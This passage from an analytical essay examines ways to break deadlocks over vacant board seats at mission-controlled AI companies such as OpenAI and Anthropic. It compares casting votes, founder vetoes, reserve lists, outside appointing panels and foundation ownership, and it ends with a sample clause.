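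Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a founder who wins every vote "invalidates the core function of the board". He expected the arrangement to stay rare because most investors would refuse it. Another investor replied that such terms sometimes only put in writing the control a founder already has. That may be true in ordinary times, but formal votes matter most when a board wants to dismiss the founder.

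Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) reports that Murati, reflecting on OpenAI in June 2026, said the structure of decision-making "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. The board vote reported at her own company, however, would have let her reject an acquisition whatever the other directors wanted. In mid-2025 she reportedly turned down a $1 billion offer.

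A weighted vote can settle what the board decides, but it can't stop people who disagree from leaving, and it did not prevent a split among the company's founders. In January 2026, the technology chief, Barret Zoph, and two colleagues told Murati that they disagreed with the company's direction. They asked her to put Zoph in charge of all technical decisions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*. She fired him two days later, and within hours all three had signed offers to rejoin OpenAI. Murati cited his performance and conduct, while Zoph said the company fired him only after learning that he was leaving. Three of the six original founders remained.

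It is unclear whether Murati still has the vote. Garfinkle notes that investors in later funding rounds can ask for more traditional terms, especially if a company has performed poorly. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with about half coming from the chipmaker Nvidia. By November 9 a $5 billion round was close but not complete, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian summary of Business Insider's reporting. A company that can raise money at more than three times its earlier valuation is in a good position to keep founder-friendly terms.

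At a company with a public mission, the founder's weighted vote protects the mission only if the founder uses it that way. The company also needs a rule for the founder's departure, because otherwise the board would lose a member and its tie-breaker at once.

### An independent nominating committee

A nominating committee searches for candidates and recommends them to the board. OpenAI Group must have one, but the California memorandum does not require one for the Foundation, whose board could deadlock over OpenAI's seats.

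A committee that only advises would change little on the test board. It might find someone both blocs like, but if it recommends someone A prefers, B can still vote no and the seat stays empty.

A stronger version would put the committee's candidate on the board unless a majority of directors objected within 30 days. Neither bloc has the four votes needed to block a candidate, so the committee could fill all three seats in about a month. The blocs would then compete for control of the committee. If three of the six directors serve on it, one bloc will have at least two members and could fill every seat with its own supporters. A committee with two members from each bloc could tie.

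Independent directors can still form a bloc, so requiring the members to be independent of the company does not solve this problem. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, none of whom worked for OpenAI, all voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that lawmakers amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. This could give safety questions a regular place on the agenda, but it would not break a tie over appointments, and a divided board might struggle to choose the committee's members.

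### Successors chosen in advance

Directors may find it easier to agree on replacements before they know who will leave. They could approve an ordered list, and the first eligible and willing person on it would take the next empty seat. On the test board, the first three such people would join at once, without a vote by the six directors.

The order of the names would matter a great deal. If each bloc had supplied half the list and the names alternated, starting with one of A's, three vacancies would bring in two of A's candidates and one of B's, giving A a 5–4 majority. Directors could also time their resignations. If the next person on the list leaned toward B, a member of B could resign without weakening the bloc, while a member of A would have a reason to stay.

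Letting each director name their own successor would avoid a deadlock over appointments. A departing director's ally would take the seat, so the balance between the blocs would stay the same. If the blogger Zvi was right to count Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd as Altman's allies, this rule could have preserved Altman's majority in 2023. But it would also let a bloc hold its seats forever, however badly it performed.

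Section 110 of Delaware's corporation law lets a board approve a list of people who will count as directors, but only if an emergency such as an attack, an epidemic or a similar disaster prevents a quorum. A dispute over candidates does not qualify. Lists of successors therefore come from general company practice rather than from plans for AI developers.

OpenAI had no such list when its board dismissed Altman. Murati said in 2026 that there had been no transition plan, according to Observer. Fan and Nguyen write that the employees who threatened to leave asked in their letter for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Taylor joined the board two days later, but Hurd did not return.

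Another option is to appoint interim directors, who serve for a fixed period while the permanent members keep looking for someone to fill the seat. OpenAI called the three directors it announced in November 2023 an "initial board", and more members joined in March 2024. Two of the three, Taylor and D'Angelo, were still directors in September 2026. Interim appointments can easily become permanent if the interim directors vote on who comes next, so a rule for them should exclude them from that vote and set an end date.

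### Separate electorates and outside appointing bodies

A tie among directors cannot keep a seat empty if someone other than the directors fills it. A lab can arrange this by assigning seats to different groups of voters, as Anthropic does with its trust and its shareholders. Suppose trustees elect five members of the test board and shareholders elect four. If two of the trustees' seats and one of the shareholders' seats are empty, each group fills its own without a vote by the sitting directors.

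As at Anthropic, the blocs would have less reason to fight over each appointment, because a new director would not change who elects the next one. B could no longer veto the shareholders' candidates, but if it shared the trustees' aims, it could expect allies in five of the nine seats.

Startups often assign seats this way, usually to protect investors rather than a mission. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture investors commonly insist on board seats because startups are risky. But if a startup struggles and has to raise money on poor terms, new investors may demand a new board that they control. A mission-controlled company could face similar pressure, so the strength of its guarantee of seats depends on the rules for changing it.

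An outside appointing body goes further and fills every vacancy. It could choose three people who side with A, three who side with B, or a mixture, so the final split could be anything from 6–3 to 3–6. The appointing body takes this power from both blocs, which can lobby it but cannot outvote it.

Anthropic's trust is the main example at an AI developer, though it fills only some of the board seats. It had elected four directors by the time Gadinis (2026) described it in teaching slides as machinery that "has never been stress-tested". The trust has not yet had to fill seats during an open conflict between its directors and the founders.

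The choice of appointing body matters as much as the rule. The president and Senate left most of the Federal Election Commission's seats empty in 2026, and Anthropic's trust took months to replace Jay Kreps. An appointing body that elects its own members can deadlock just as the board whose seats it fills can. An institution with many members and other work is less likely to have this problem.

### Foundation-owned companies

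In Denmark, the Carlsberg Foundation holds most of the votes in the Carlsberg brewing company, which its founder left to it in the 1880s. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's five directors from its own members, so it could fill a seat even if the sitting directors were evenly split between two candidates.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, is closer to OpenAI's model. The foundation's board elects most of its own members, and employees elect some others. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board could not agree on how many of the company's directors to replace. The company's chair and six other directors announced they would step down, and shareholders elected new directors the next month. The foundation's chair also became the company's chair. A foundation with most of the votes can therefore settle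 a dispute over the company's board seats quickly, as long as its own board agrees.

These foundations are weaker evidence about AI developers than their long histories might suggest. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that Novo Nordisk and the trust-controlled Hershey chocolate company have missions that fit well with investors' interests. A foundation that wants a drug company to thrive rarely has to choose between its mission and the company's profits. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but they have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it.

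Fried and Reiter found only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where people who choose their own successors can override investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would elect their own successors. The independent directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled the brand's finances and operations.

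Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their conflicts privately for about 20 years. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently.

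Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman. The attempt endangered investors. Fried and Reiter argue that it also hurt the mission, because Altman returned and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. They predict that few companies will choose such a structure again unless investors can remove the people in charge of the mission, as a supermajority could at Anthropic under the arrangement they describe.

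If they are right, breaking ties has a drawback that the test case does not show. The directors of Ben & Jerry's caused trouble because they could act, not because they were deadlocked. A rule that fills seats quickly makes a mission-controlled board more capable of overruling investors, which could be good or bad. But the argument is based on two crises, and Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The OpenAI board of 2023 also had three empty seats, so its failure may have resulted as much from those vacancies as from directors choosing their own successors.

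*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), the pair's summary of their paper, concludes that OpenAI's restructuring did little to reduce the risk. An investor override would reduce it but would be a poor tie-breaker for the test board, because investors could use it to remove B's directors, and A would then fill every seat.

### A deadline with a default appointment

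A default appointment fills a seat by a preset method if the directors miss a deadline. International arbitration uses this approach. Under rules from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, each side in a dispute can pick one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If they have not agreed within 30 days, an outside authority chooses.

Anthropic's documents contain two related rules that keep a group from blocking an outcome by doing nothing, though neither rule fills a seat. The trust would have gained its third director's seat in May 2027 even if the company's board had never confirmed that Anthropic had raised enough money. And if the members of Founder LLC cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the other shareholders' votes. Default appointments to a board come from general practice, not from a published plan for an AI developer.

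On the test board, the blocs would have until the deadline to agree. If they didn't, the default alone would decide the result, for instance by a draw between the two blocs' candidates. If the board drew separately for each of the three seats, each bloc would have a one in eight chance of winning all three and a three in eight chance of winning exactly two. The board would have to hold all three draws together, because otherwise the first winner's bloc would have a 4–3 majority and could fill the other seats by vote.

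A default works best when neither bloc can predict whom it will favor. In the earlier example, a full board gave each bloc 1 point, winning control added 5, and losing it subtracted 5. If a bloc thinks the default is equally likely to favor either side, waiting is worth 1 point. Accepting an evenly balanced neutral candidate is worth the same and gives the bloc a fuller board sooner. But if the bloc thinks it has a 70% chance of getting its way, waiting is worth 3 points (1 + 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), and it will reject every compromise until the deadline passes.

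### How the rules compare

The table applies to the 3–3 board with three empty seats. B is the mission side, and "veto" means its power to block A's candidates.

| Rule | Does it fill the seats? | How fast? | Does B keep its veto? | Can one side trigger it on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of seats | No, once the board is tied | Does not apply | Yes, while the tie lasts | No, but a bloc can gain by pushing out an opponent |
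| Chair's casting vote | Yes | One meeting | Only if B holds the chair | Yes, the chair's bloc can force a tie |
| Weighted founder vote | Yes | One meeting | Only if the founder sides with B | Yes, the founder can use it at any time |
| Nominating committee that advises | Only if the blocs agree | No set time | Yes | No |
| Nominating committee whose choice stands unless a majority objects | Yes | About a month | Only through its places on the committee | Yes, if a bloc controls the committee |
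| Successors named in advance | Yes, until the list runs out | Immediately | Only when the board approves the list | Yes, by timing resignations |
| Separate electorates | Yes, if each group acts | Weeks or months | No, but it may have allies in guaranteed seats | No |
| Outside appointing body | Yes, if it acts | Weeks to more than a year | No | No, but both sides can lobby |
| Deadline and default appointment | Yes | At the deadline | It depends on the default | Yes, by refusing to agree |

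The fastest rules are also the easiest for one side to exploit, while slower ones depend on outsiders who may not act. A board could combine a deadline to force action, an outside panel to choose the directors, and a reserve list in case the panel fails. It could also bar directors appointed this way from choosing later ones, so that each bloc keeps its veto over permanent members.

### A sample clause

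A clause for a self-perpetuating board with nine seats might read:

1. Two-thirds of the electing directors may fill a vacant seat. All directors are electing directors except those who join under paragraph 2.
2. If a seat has been vacant for 90 days, the Appointing Panel shall fill it from the Reserve List within 30 days. If the panel does not, the first eligible person on the list who accepts takes the seat.
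3. The Reserve List names at least six people in order. Two-thirds of the electing directors must approve any new list, and the old list stays in force until they do.
4. Nobody may join under paragraph 2 who works for the company, does business with it or has a financial stake in it or a competitor.
5. A director who joins under paragraph 2 serves until the electing directors fill the seat. Each year the panel shall either renew the appointment or choose someone else from the list. The director votes on everything except the appointment and removal of directors.
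6. If fewer than five electing directors remain, all directors become electing directors.

On the test board, an appointment under paragraph 1 would still take four of the six votes. If the blocs had not agreed after 90 days, the panel would have another 30 days to choose three directors. The full board would then have three directors from A, three from B and the three newcomers. Dismissing the chief executive would take five votes if everyone took part, so B would need to persuade two of the newcomers. Permanent appointments would still require support from both blocs.

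The default also makes it safer to require a two-thirds vote for permanent appointments, which could otherwise leave seats empty for years. If one of B's directors resigned, A would lead the electing directors 3–2. Under simple majority voting, A could then fill every empty seat. A two-thirds rule would require four of the five votes, so A could no longer win control by waiting for a single opponent to leave.

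If this clause had applied in 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit would have had a full board before it dismissed Altman. The deadline for replacing Hoffman would have passed by the end of May, the one for Zilis on July 21 and the one for Hurd on November 10, a week before OpenAI announced the dismissal. The four directors who wanted Altman to go would have needed a fifth vote for a majority of nine. They might have got it, but they would have had to convince one of the three new directors, who had not been part of the dispute.

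The clause could still fail in several ways. For example, a bloc might reject every candidate and wait for the newcomers if it expects them to favor it. Newcomers cannot vote on appointments, so the bloc would gain less than under a simpler default, but they could still help it win other votes, including one on the chief executive.

The reserve list could go out of date if people on it join a competitor, buy shares or lose interest, and a bloc that likes the old list can stop a new one from being adopted. If nobody on the list is still eligible, the seat stays empty, and the only option left may be to ask a court to appoint a custodian. Requiring the panel to replace anyone who becomes ineligible would help, but it would also give the panel more power over the board.

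The panel needs to be designed as carefully as any other appointing body. Its members could come from three outside institutions named in the charter, so that no bloc controls them. If the panel failed to act, the seat would go to the first person on the list, so a panel member who preferred that person might delay.

The directors could dispute whether a seat is vacant. If one bloc claimed that a resignation was invalid, it might stop the 90-day clock until the Court of Chancery decided who held the seat. The clause could let the panel appoint a temporary director while the case was pending.

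The two blocs might also work together to keep outsiders away by abolishing the three empty seats on the 89th day or repealing the clause. To prevent this, the charter could require the panel's consent for either change. That would make a bad clause harder to correct, so the charter might let a court approve the change if the panel unreasonably refused consent.

Paragraph 6 keeps one or two surviving electing directors from choosing the whole board, but a bloc on good terms with the newcomers could exploit it by having two of its members resign to give the newcomers a vote on appointments. Few blocs would take that risk, because they would be exchanging two reliable votes for several uncertain ones.

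At OpenAI, the clause would belong in the Foundation's charter. Letting an outside panel fill seats at OpenAI Group directly would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, and OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general first. Even a change limited to the Foundation might count as a significant change in governance and require notice to Delaware.

The clause might never be adopted if the board waits too long. Directors can agree on a neutral panel and a reserve list most easily when they do not know which side the rules will help. Once the board has split 3–3, adopting the clause requires votes from both blocs, and the bloc that is content to leave the seats empty can refuse.
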